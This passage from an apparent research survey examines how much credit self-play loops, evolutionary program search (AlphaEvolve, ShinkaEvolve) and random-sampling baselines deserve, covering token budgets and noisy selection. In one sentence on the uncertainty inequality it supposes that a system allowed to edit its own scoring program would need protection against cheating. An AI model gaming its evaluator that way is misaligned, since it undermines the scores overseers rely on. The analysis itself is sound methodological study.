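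A part's importance also depends on the system around it, so an ablation in one loop is a poor guide to how much credit the same part deserves in another. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) describes another loop with a proposer and a solver, in which the solver soon stopped improving when the researchers froze the proposer. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to optimization problems. Training the proposer helped there too, but performance fell most when the researchers removed solver training or simplified the solver's reward to right or wrong.

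### What "zero data" leaves in place

*SPADE* (2026) lists Absolute Zero among the "fully data-free methods", but that description is fair only for the problems used in the loop. The base model still learned from human text and code, and it affects how much the loop adds as well as the starting score. The same loop added 3.2 points to Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points to coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter coding model began 3.6 points behind the plain version in mathematics and ended 0.7 points ahead. Its knowledge of code seems to have made the loop more productive, which is an interaction between the base model and the loop.

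Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* that models trained with the Absolute Zero code beat their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but not when each had many. This suggests that the loop mostly made the models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find with enough attempts.

People had also chosen Python, the three kinds of task, the prompts, the forbidden packages and the reward rules. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares the reward rules of Absolute Zero and a similar loop, R-Zero, and describes each as "encoding a specific learning bias". When Chae and colleagues changed Absolute Zero's rule so that the proposer earned most for tasks the model solved half the time, as in R-Zero, accuracy fell by 2%. The loop evidently does not depend on one exact formula, but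 every version needs some rule, and a person wrote each rule they tried.

Researchers cannot remove the evaluator in the same way. Without the executor, Absolute Zero would have no correct answers and no rewards, just as AlphaGo Zero would have nothing to learn from if no rule determined the winner. The closest available test is to make the reward meaningless. When the Dual-Play researchers hid the proposer's answers and rewarded the solver at random, the solver's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell to nearly zero. This shows that a meaningful reward was necessary, but it cannot measure the evaluator's share of the credit, because the random reward destroyed abilities that the base model had before the loop began. Some newer loops, such as *J-Zero* (2026), add a judge to the proposer and solver, which changes the source of evaluation but does not remove the need for it.

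### Removing the base model

Researchers can remove the base model more easily if they accept a much more modest goal. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language, a computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict the bytes they output. The generator earns a reward when a program would move the learner further in the direction of its recent learning. Neither network trains on natural data, but the learner gets better at predicting text, images, music and speech as the self-play continues.

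The researchers also ran a control that drew programs from a fixed distribution over the same language. It improved much more slowly, so the designers' choice of a language that can express any computation does not fully explain the gain. The generator wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas the fixed distribution would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. This control is better evidence for the loop than removing the human examples alone, because it kept the program space and removed only the adaptation.

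This success is not comparable with Absolute Zero's. The models have fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers tested how well they predict bytes and pick up simple patterns from examples, not whether they can solve competition mathematics. A model that has never seen human text also cannot know particular facts about the world. In another comparison, data from grammars that people designed to resemble the structure of language gave better results on text and code but worse results on images, music and speech.

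Even here, the training depended on human choices. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs for being hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by adding random bytes. They chose the final reward after trying several alternatives in small experiments. The artificial data gave them no obvious criterion for choosing settings such as the learning rate, so they used the learner's average error on web text and DNA. Natural data therefore influenced the settings, although the learner never trained on it.

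## AlphaEvolve and mathematical bounds: random sampling as the control

The random-sampling baseline, or best-of-n, removes the loop and keeps what people supplied, whereas the Go and Absolute Zero experiments kept the loop and removed some of the human contributions. Researchers give the same model the same prompt many times and keep its best answer. This control works well for systems that search for mathematical constructions by writing programs, because a short script can check each answer exactly.

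### Program search with a language model

FunSearch, DeepMind's first system of this kind, rewrote one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and can work with thousands of samples. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

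A diagram in the AlphaEvolve paper assigns "What?" to a human and "How?" to the system. In practice the user also decides part of the "how", by choosing whether the evolved program writes down a solution directly, constructs one by a rule, or searches for one within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues found that different choices suited different problems.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers mostly test similar open-source systems. One is Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). It can favor parent programs with high scores and few offspring. It discards new programs that are nearly identical to old ones, and sends more requests to the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square after trying only 150 programs.

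The designers of these systems have also run ablations. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, improved as its language model did. This shows that the base model matters, but not how much the loop adds to it. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, comes closer to measuring this. It tests a "no evolution" configuration that repeats the initial prompt and never shows the model another solution. On a problem with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

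Ablations like this one tend to favor the full system, because its designers usually tune it as a whole and then remove a part without retuning the rest. Comparing the full system with a simple method that someone has tried to make work is a harder test.

### The precedent in neural architecture search

Researchers in neural architecture search had learned this a few years earlier. In that field, a program chooses the design of a neural network, such as which operations it applies and how they connect. Papers on new methods often included a comparison with random search, but let the random search try very few networks. The paper on ENAS, a leading method, evaluated one random network, and the paper on DARTS, another leading method, evaluated eight on a language task.

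In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same search space as DARTS and about the same amount of compute. It tried more than 300 networks by abandoning unpromising ones early in training. On a standard text-prediction test, it reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better), against published figures of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. The random baseline in the DARTS paper had scored 59.4, so the stronger baseline reduced DARTS's lead from 3.7 points to 0.7.

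A second version of random search, which trained one set of weights for all candidate networks, reached 55.5 and beat DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated it with different random seeds, it reached 56.5. The two runs therefore differed by more than the remaining gap between DARTS and random search. A hand-designed network scored 54.4, better than any of them, but it used an output layer that the others lacked.

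Random search did well partly because DARTS's designers had built a search space in which good networks were common. This control cannot measure that contribution.

### Two baselines and nine problems

Gideoni and colleagues applied this control to program search with two baselines. The simpler one repeatedly sends the same prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, runs every program that comes back, and keeps the best. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, draws 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and adds them and their results to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. Since better programs are no more likely to be passed on, it is in effect an evolutionary loop without selection, apart from keeping the best result at the end.

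The comparison covered nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The prompts contained little beyond the problem statement. ShinkaEvolve used Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper models from the same family.

| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
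| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
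| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. Sequential sampling, the stronger baseline, also showed the model some of its earlier work, so the experiment is better evidence against ShinkaEvolve's complex design than against feedback in general.

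The comparison seems to have been fair to ShinkaEvolve. Its default settings were not competitive, so Gideoni and colleagues tuned it slightly, and they did not tune their own baselines thoroughly. Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's first author, helped with the runs.

The effect of expert hints on ShinkaEvolve seems to depend on its starting program. When it began from a program that arranged the circles in rings, it succeeded in all three runs with hints but only one of three without. When it began from a much cruder program, with tiny circles in fixed positions, it reached the same packing, 2.63598, in all three runs without hints. The hints may therefore mainly have compensated for a misleading starting program, which was also a designer input.

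The same expert prompt made both baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers had watched ShinkaEvolve make mistakes and added an instruction against each, which would not help a method that makes different mistakes. But when Gideoni and colleagues gave independent sampling a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centers, it found the 2.63598 packing within 1,000 samples. The value of a hint depends on the search that uses it, so a comparison can credit a loop with an improvement that came from a prompt written for that loop. Lange and colleagues had compared ShinkaEvolve with published results from other systems whose prompts contained different hints.

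### The uncertainty inequality

Every method tied on the uncertainty inequality, and the reason for the tie is more useful for dividing credit than any of the wins. For an even function *f*, let *A*(*f*) be the smallest radius beyond which *f* is never negative, and let *f̂* be its Fourier transform. If neither *f* nor *f̂* is positive at zero, the product *A*(*f*)·*A*(*f̂*) is at least some constant *C*. Mathematicians want to know the largest such *C*. The product for any one such function is an upper bound on *C*, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

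In 2017, Gonçalves and two co-authors considered functions of the form

*f*(*x*) = Σ *α*ₙ *H*₄ₙ(√(2π) *x*) e^(−π*x*²),

where the *H*₄ₙ are Hermite polynomials, a standard family. Each such function is its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply *A*(*f*)². They kept the four coefficients *α*₀ to *α*₃, chose them so that *f*(0) = 0, and optimized them numerically. This gave a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family and got 0.3521.

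The condition *f*(0) = 0 fixes one of the four coefficients, and multiplying *f* by a positive number does not change where it is negative. This left the search only two degrees of freedom, so it is not surprising that a large evolutionary system and simple independent sampling reached the same result.

Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem by rescaling the polynomials, which had caused numerical errors at high orders, and allowing eight coefficients instead of four. With another $20 each, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached a bound of 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's search had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the reformulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, roughly twenty times as much.

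This is a rare case in which the shares of credit simply add up, because the two changes did not interact. Replacing independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve gained nothing in either formulation, and changing the formulation gained 0.0039 with either method. Of the two changes, the reformulation therefore gets all the credit for the step from 0.3521 to 0.3482.

But the loop could not have widened the search space itself, because the scoring program accepted only three numbers. People get the credit for that change partly because only they were allowed to make it. A system with permission to edit the scoring program, and some protection against cheating, might have found the same improvement. The experiment also doesn't show that the language model was needed. Someone could test this by running an ordinary numerical optimizer on the eight coefficients. If it also reached 0.3482, the model would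 have contributed nothing to this bound.

The researchers also narrowed the search space for three other problems. When they capped the radius of the circles at 0.1, all three methods found a packing of 2.514. With only ten steps in the function for Erdős's problem, all three reached 0.3824, and with the same limit on the second autocorrelation inequality they came within 0.001 of each other. Excluding the best solutions was bound to worsen the results, but the three methods again scored about the same, as one would expect if the search space determined the best score they could reach.

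AlphaEvolve-style systems usually ask the model for one program that outputs a finished solution. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), from a different team, instead asks for three functions: one to create a starting point, one to improve a solution and one to disturb it. A fixed, human-written routine then alternates disturbance and improvement and keeps whatever is better. With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, this method packed 11 hexagons into a larger hexagon of side 3.9245, while the usual one-program setup needed 3.9296.

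On the second autocorrelation inequality, the redesign raised the bound from 0.9478 to 0.9512, and an expert's light edits to the evolved program then raised it to a record 0.96258. The edits deserve only part of the credit for the last step, because they let the program start from a solution that AlphaEvolve had found in later work, which already scored 0.96102.

A $20 budget excludes the work of finding a good formulation. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

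### Selection from noisy scores

A mathematical bound is either valid or not, so the best of 2,000 programs is as good as its score. This isn't true when the score is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with a second task from the ShinkaEvolve paper, in which the search had to design a scaffold that answers questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by calling a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. ShinkaEvolve's winning design uses seven calls. Three "experts" solve the question in different styles, a skeptical reviewer checks each solution, and an "editor-in-chief" writes the final answer. Lange and colleagues reported that the design significantly outperformed hand-designed scaffolds, including majority voting.

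Each search scored its scaffolds by asking the 30 questions from 2024 three times each, then picked the highest scorer. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an earlier system called ADAS all scored more than 10 percentage points lower than they had on the 2024 questions. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question ten times and takes the most common answer dropped only about 5 points and scored highest on the 2025 questions. With ten evaluations per question instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

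The winners' scores were too high because the searches selected them for scoring highest. Suppose a scaffold's measured score is its true accuracy plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If 50 scaffolds are equally good and their errors are normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 2.25σ above their true accuracy. Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing σ to half a point for a typical scaffold would take more than 60 evaluations of each AIME 2025 question. Since σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of evaluations, it would be about 0.5 × √20, or 2.2 points, with three evaluations. The best of 50 identical scaffolds would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy on average.

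That roughly accounts for the drop. The majority vote was fixed in advance, so its 5-point loss mostly reflects harder questions in 2025. Adding another 5 points for false advantage gives a loss of about 10 points for the searched scaffolds.

Real scaffolds differ in quality, so picking the top score does help, but by less than it seems to. If true accuracies vary with standard deviation τ and measurement noise has standard deviation σ, on average only τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real. With τ at 1 point and σ at 2.2, this is about a sixth. Adding candidates increases the apparent lead but not this fraction, so a longer search can produce ever better scores while the scaffolds barely improve.

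To test whether selection was the problem, the researchers re-evaluated the promising scaffolds from independent sampling on a larger set of questions before choosing one. The chosen scaffold matched the hand-written one, a ten-call majority vote, on the test. Independent sampling had proposed scaffolds good enough to tie, but the evaluator had been too noisy to identify them. Anyone comparing only the reported validation scores would have credited the loop for what was mostly luck.

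### How far the control can be trusted

The comparison between methods is noisy, even though the bounds themselves are not. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because the three methods together cost more than $70 each time. For independent sampling, they could estimate the effect of luck from the programs they had already sampled. If *c* of *n* sampled programs match ShinkaEvolve's result, the chance that a smaller budget of *k* programs includes at least one of them is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. This calculation doesn't work for a single run of a loop, because its later programs depend on its earlier ones.

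*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) shows that the number of runs can change which system scores higher. On a Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had a higher expected score than EvoX when each ran once, 0.0304 to 0.0296. With the best of 40 runs, EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350. The extra runs raised both scores by far more than the gap between the two systems. In the table of nine problems, sequential sampling leads ShinkaEvolve on Heilbronn triangles by only 0.0009, which could easily be luck.

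The headline count has also changed between versions. In a workshop version, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. Their 2025 summary gives seven for the sequential baseline, and the best figure in the later paper is six. The conclusion that simple methods are competitive still holds, but the exact number deserves little weight.

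Comparisons with AlphaEvolve are weaker still. Sequential sampling equaled or beat its published results on four problems, probably with much less money and fewer hints, but AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown. The baselines also used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0. On the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the three methods in the $20 comparison exceeded 438. The record before AlphaEvolve was 592, so a tie among methods this far below it is little evidence of which would be better at extending the record.

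When the loop and random sampling tie, the designers still don't deserve all the credit, because the sampler is a strong base model. Its samples are random only in that they are drawn independently. Each program it writes can run for up to five minutes, and many use that time to run their own search. ShinkaEvolve's best circle-packing program, for instance, combines two standard methods, a gradient-based optimizer and simulated annealing. Kravatskiy and colleagues found that the first programs Gemini 3 Pro wrote from a single prompt were already varied and competitive.

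Weaker models may depend more on the loop. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) used GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model whose training data ended about a year before AlphaEvolve appeared, so it could not have memorized the published solutions. With 5,000 programs per method, the paper's new search algorithm matched or beat the bounds from both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines on every problem. CodeEvolve also used a fairly small model when it outperformed repeated prompting. These experiments differ from the $20 comparison in algorithm and budget as well as in model, so they only suggest that the loop adds less when the model is stronger.

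Larger budgets create other problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) compares a method that trains the model during the search with the best of 25,600 independent samples and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, at the same number of samples. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its replies ran out of room. A loss for OpenEvolve under those conditions would not show that evolution was useless, even though the nominal budgets were equal.

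Some tasks need simpler feedback, such as error messages, but no elaborate archive. Gideoni and colleagues' sequential baseline matched or beat AIDE, an agent built for machine learning competitions, on six of ten competitions with a 24-hour limit. But the model's first drafts almost never ran without errors, so the researchers had to add a step to both baselines that used the error messages to repair programs until they worked.

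*AgentDiscover* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares an agent that has very little search machinery around it with four search frameworks, including ShinkaEvolve. In repeated runs on nine tasks, the agent had the better average on all nine. Such an agent still sees the results of its attempts, so its success is evidence against fixed evolutionary procedures, not against learning from results.

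### The same question at hundreds of dollars per problem

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on open problems, with far more money. Their agents write proofs in Lean, a language in which a compiler checks every logical step. In the basic agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each writes part of a proof, reads the compiler's errors, tries again, and leaves notes for its next session. The full agent adds AlphaProof, a specialized theorem prover, and an evolutionary search in which the copies share their partial proofs. Checking whether a proof is complete doesn't show which partial proofs are better, so a cheaper model ranks them by how promising they look.

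The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the basic agent 100 independent attempts at each of the nine, and it solved them all. None of the results therefore required the full agent's additions, sharing partial proofs and calling AlphaProof, but these did affect the cost. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems and cost about twice as much on the others.

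The nine problems were included because the full agent had solved them, so the basic agent could at best match it. Any problem that only the basic agent could solve would be missing. The full agent's costs are also based on only ten attempts per problem. Each copy of the basic agent runs its own loop with the compiler, so it is not a pure sampling control. The comparison isolates what the copies gained from AlphaProof and from one another, but does not measure the value of the compiler's feedback.

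Changing the model mattered much more than changing the agent. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems when the researchers ran it with two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. The researchers had chosen the full agent for the 353 problems because simpler loops were then doing poorly on competition mathematics. By the time they compared the two agents, the models had improved enough for the basic one to match the full one on everything except cost. The researchers expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

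## Programming contests: what counts as an equal budget

A comparison between a loop and random sampling is fair only if both get the same budget, but the budget can be measured in programs, tokens, dollars or hours. Gideoni and colleagues matched dollars for mathematical bounds, hours for machine learning competitions, and the number of programs tested for ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization problems from contests on the Japanese website AtCoder. One problem is to write a program that plans a patrol route for a camera car. The best possible solutions are unknown, so a search improves its program on a few public test cases, and the benchmark scores the final program on hidden ones.

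On a ten-problem subset called Lite, Gideoni and colleagues let ShinkaEvolve and their two baselines, independent sampling and sequential sampling, test 50 programs per problem. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. The researchers suggest that ShinkaEvolve did worse because it sometimes edited parts of a file instead of writing a whole program, or because building strictly on earlier programs led it to pursue poor approaches. A longer run might also have suited ShinkaEvolve better, since it started slowly on the mathematical problems.

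A budget measured in programs ignores that some programs take more tokens to generate than others. Sequential sampling uses more tokens per program than independent sampling because its prompts are longer, and a search that keeps an archive can use even more.

### How a ranking can flip

Suppose an archive search spends 20,000 tokens on each program it tests, and independent sampling spends 5,000. These are their scores, with invented numbers:

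| Programs tested | Archive search | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| 50 | not needed here | 1,400 |
| 80 | not needed here | 1,450 |

When each method tests 20 programs, the archive search scores 100 points higher than independent sampling. When each gets 400,000 tokens, the archive search still tests only 20 programs, while sampling tests 80 and scores 50 points higher. Sampling needs 2.5 times as many programs to match the archive search's score of 1,400, so the archive search can win at this token budget only if it uses less than 2.5 times as many tokens per program, and here it uses four times as many.

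Comparing methods at an equal number of programs shows whether looking at earlier work makes each new program better, and comparing them at equal tokens shows whether that improvement justifies the tokens used. A loop can therefore deserve credit for better proposals and still be a poor use of the budget. If every test is a long training run, the number of programs is the more sensible budget, but if tests need almost no compute, tokens matter more.

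### One ledger for every search

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, compared searches on all 40 ALE-Bench problems with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 600,000 tokens per problem. They recorded their predictions before each experiment. A ledger charged every call to the model, including calls that wrote no program, such as those for taking notes. After *n* calls it stood at

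*S*ₙ = Σ (*p*_c + *q*_c),

where *p*_c is the number of tokens in the prompt of call *c* and *q*_c the number in the reply, including the model's reasoning. A search could start another call only while *S*ₙ was below the budget. The ledger also recorded the total at which each program arrived, so one run shows what the search would have submitted at any smaller budget.

The table below gives the number of tokens per tested program, which is the token budget divided by the average number of programs tested per problem. Scores are in AtCoder's performance points, averaged over three runs in which each search had access to five public cases.

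| Search | How it writes a program | Programs | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | From the problem statement alone | 96 | 6,300 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | From a parent and other archived programs | 27 | 22,200 | 1402 |
| AIDE | By extending the best program in a tree | 47 | 12,800 | 1429 |
| Sequential refinement | By revising in one long chain | 36 | 16,700 | 1458 |
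| Independent refinement | By revising for six turns, then starting afresh | 54 | 11,100 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | By revising in short attempts, most of which start from the best program so far | 41 | 14,600 | 1542 |

The port, the researchers' adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, had to write its own starting program within the budget. FlashEvolve is their own method. Independent refinement is much simpler, yet it beat the port by 158 points and best-of-n by more than 130, and both leads are statistically clear. It also scored slightly above FlashEvolve, though that difference could easily be chance. The result is more believable because it made most of the researchers' own design look unnecessary, so they had little reason to favor it.

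### Why revision won

Each turn of independent refinement gives the model the problem, the attempt's best program and that program's test results. If the latest program did worse, the model gets that one too. Best-of-n tested nearly twice as many programs but never repaired them. The port revised programs, but material from its archive filled almost half of each revision prompt, and a fifth of its revision calls produced no program to test.

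The port's higher token use per program does not fully explain its low score. In an earlier batch of runs, Xu and colleagues gave it 1.2 million tokens, enough to test 47 programs. FlashEvolve tested 39 with half the tokens and still scored 108 points more, so the port also gained less from each program. When each had tested ten programs, however, the port was 13 points ahead. After 20 it was 154 behind, but only 11 problems had enough programs in every run for that comparison. Neither difference is statistically clear.

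In another experiment, the researchers tested what the model learned from the feedback by removing the error messages and individual results, leaving only the number of valid cases and the total score. In independent refinement, the share of partly failing programs that were fully repaired on the next turn fell from 52% to 36%, so detailed feedback evidently helps with repairs. The final scores also fell, but by at most 42 points, which is too little to rule out chance.

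Xu and colleagues tested starting new attempts from the best program so far, which is close to what people usually mean by a loop that builds on its successes. With five runs per version and the same number of turns per attempt, this added 41 points, less than the 47 that five runs could reliably detect. A working program saves the model from starting over, but it makes every prompt longer and tends to commit the search to one algorithm. When FlashEvolve started from the best program, the next program used a different kind of algorithm 66% of the time, compared with 86% when the prompt gave only a summary and asked for something different.

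The best program found so far can also be a worthless starting point. On one problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in nine of 18 runs. In all nine, the first program it kept had passed no public test cases. Other failing programs only tied with it, so it remained the "best" and FlashEvolve repeatedly started new attempts from it. Sequential refinement, which never cut its chain of revisions short, found valid programs for the same problem.

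These experiments support crediting the loop for a short cycle of testing and revising, but not clearly for anything it carries from one attempt to the next. Even the benefit of testing and revising may not hold everywhere. Xu and colleagues also ran the six searches on ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, and scored each search as a percentage of the best result that any of the six reached on each case. Best-of-n scored 75.2%, independent refinement 73.2%, and the port 62.1%. On these contests, the evidence against the port's use of an archive therefore held up better than the evidence against plain sampling.

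### Tokens, dollars and hours

Runs that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. On the Lite problems, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 per problem for best-of-n but $3.56 for the port. Providers charge more for output than for prompts, and best-of-n uses more of its tokens on output because its prompts are short. For $6.11, the port could have used about a million tokens. Doubling its tokens to 1.2 million added 54 points in the earlier batch, and it trailed best-of-n by 24 points in the table. An equal dollar budget might therefore reverse their order, though the gap is small enough to be chance under either budget.

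Another way to use fewer tokens per program is to ask for several programs at once. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that requests up to seven different programs in a single call, so that they share one prompt. The researchers compared it, on the uncertainty inequality, with a version that made a separate call for each program. With about four million tokens each, TurboEvolve tested 800 programs and the other version about 173, and TurboEvolve's average bound was 6.6% lower (lower is better). With about 800 programs each, it was still 4.9% lower. Most of the advantage therefore remained when both versions tested the same number of programs, perhaps because the model can write more varied programs when it writes them together.

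Yang and colleagues also matched methods separately on input tokens, output tokens, cached input, dollars, evaluator computing and running time. TurboEvolve came first in 55 of the 64 comparisons for which they had enough data, and second in the rest. This is stronger evidence than a win under one budget, but when one resource is matched, the others can still differ. On circle packing, TurboEvolve and OpenEvolve each used about $1.95 of model calls, but TurboEvolve tested 797 programs to OpenEvolve's 107, used 3.5 times as much computing to test them, and took nearly twice as long. These differences hardly matter when a test takes little computing, but they would matter a great deal if each test trained a neural network.

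### A radio network where evolution kept improving

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, found that evolution does help when both sides test the same number of programs, although the ALE-Bench result at 50 programs might suggest otherwise. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write controllers that divide a mobile network's capacity among four services with guaranteed speeds and one without. The signal for each service fades at different times, and there is never enough capacity to meet all four guarantees, so the controller must keep deciding which to give up.

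Each method made 64 proposals per run, in ten runs. Prompting alone drew all 64 from the same task description. Evolution drew 16, then made 12 rounds of four revisions, each based on one of the four best programs and a summary of how it had performed. Prompting alone improved little after its first draws, while evolution kept improving. The controllers that the searches chose then ran on 200 new simulations:

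| Method | Starting program's score during search | Final score on new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | none | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | none | 0.327 |
| Evolution from a fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 |
| Evolution from a short greedy program | 0.204 | 0.608 |
| Evolution from a program found by prompting | 0.297 | 0.436 |
| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.677 |
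| Evolution from an earlier evolved champion | 0.678 | 0.712 |
| Expert's rule, with no search | 0.541 | 0.613 |

The columns use different scales, since the score during search is the worst of 16 simulations and the final score is an average. Runs varied a lot, and evolution's lead of 0.169 over prompting alone is only about twice its standard error. Evolution's revision prompts were also longer, so it used more tokens for the same number of proposals. But prompting alone had nearly stopped improving, and more draws would probably not have closed the gap.

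This result fits Xu and colleagues' findings better than it first appears. Each revision prompt contained one parent and its results but no collection of archived programs, much like a turn of refinement. The small model also wrote poor controllers on its first try. In a simpler version of the task, none of 144 controllers written without feedback beat a fixed division of capacity, but evolution found one that did.

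The starting programs mattered at least as much as evolution. The fixed-threshold rule was a very bad controller, yet starting from it raised the final score from 0.327 to 0.529. Its code contained a formula for converting signal quality into speed, which Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari had left out of the task description. The program's low score did not reflect how useful the formula was. A fair test of the rest of the program would include the formula in every method's prompt, but the comparison has no such run.

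Evolution that started from the expert's rule added 0.064 to the rule's own score, so most of the final score was available without the loop. In another case, a person read an evolved controller and found that it overestimated speeds fivefold. Correcting one number raised its score on the search simulations from 0.323 to 0.726, with no further proposals. That correction would not count against a budget that includes only the model's proposals.

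### Costs outside the ledger

AIDE² has the same problem on a larger scale. On ALE-Bench Lite, using Gemini 3 Flash with a cap of $5 per problem per run, Srikanth and colleagues scored their starting agent at 1536, their human-engineered agent at 1511, and the final agent from the eight-day run at 1790. The cap covers the model's tokens and the compute for running the programs. It excludes the cost of the eight-day run, in which the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites and each working agent ran on a whole set of tasks. Some of those tasks were programming problems of the same general kind, though none came from ALE-Bench.

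Xu and colleagues ran independent refinement under nearly the same $5 protocol and got 1566. The self-improved agent's lead of 224 points is impressive, even allowing for differences between the two setups, but it does not show that self-improvement was the cheaper way to get a good score. If development costs *D* dollars and people use the agent on *N* problems at *b* dollars each, the full cost per problem is *b* + *D*/*N*. Suppose the eight-day run cost $10,000, an invented figure. That would raise the cost per problem from $5 to $15 if the agent were used on 1,000 problems, but would add only a cent per problem if it were used on a million. The development cost therefore matters much more to someone who wants to solve ten problems than to someone who will use the agent every day.

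The choice of budget may also affect how much the loop seems to have improved the agent. The final agent keeps only a short summary of earlier attempts, and by the end of an ALE-Bench run its prompts were about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's. When the cap is in dollars, shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts. On FML-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where the cap was 100 steps instead, the final agent scored 19.9% and the human-engineered one 19.6%. The benchmarks also differed in their tasks and models, so the comparison is only weak evidence that part of the ALE-Bench lead came from cheaper steps rather than better ideas. Making steps cheaper is still an achievement of the loop.

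Human work on a search is also easy to leave out. Xu and colleagues developed FlashEvolve using ten of the 40 ALE-Bench problems. With five public cases, it beat best-of-n by 260 points on those ten but by only 67 on the other 30, where the lead could be chance. The 600,000-token budget does not include the tokens and hours spent tuning it. Published results can also start from programs that another system used its own budget to produce. ShinkaEvolve's ALE-Bench results began with programs written by ALE-Agent, another search system, whose full version costs about $100 per problem. When Xu and colleagues made their port of ShinkaEvolve write its own starting program, that took 279,000 tokens on one problem, almost half the budget.

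None of these budgets includes the cost of training the base model, although the choice of model can change the scores a great deal. Under Xu and colleagues' own, more lenient scoring, best-of-n with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1843 on the 40 problems. None of their searches with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1700 on the same problems and token budget.

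## The Darwin Gödel Machine: switching off self-modification

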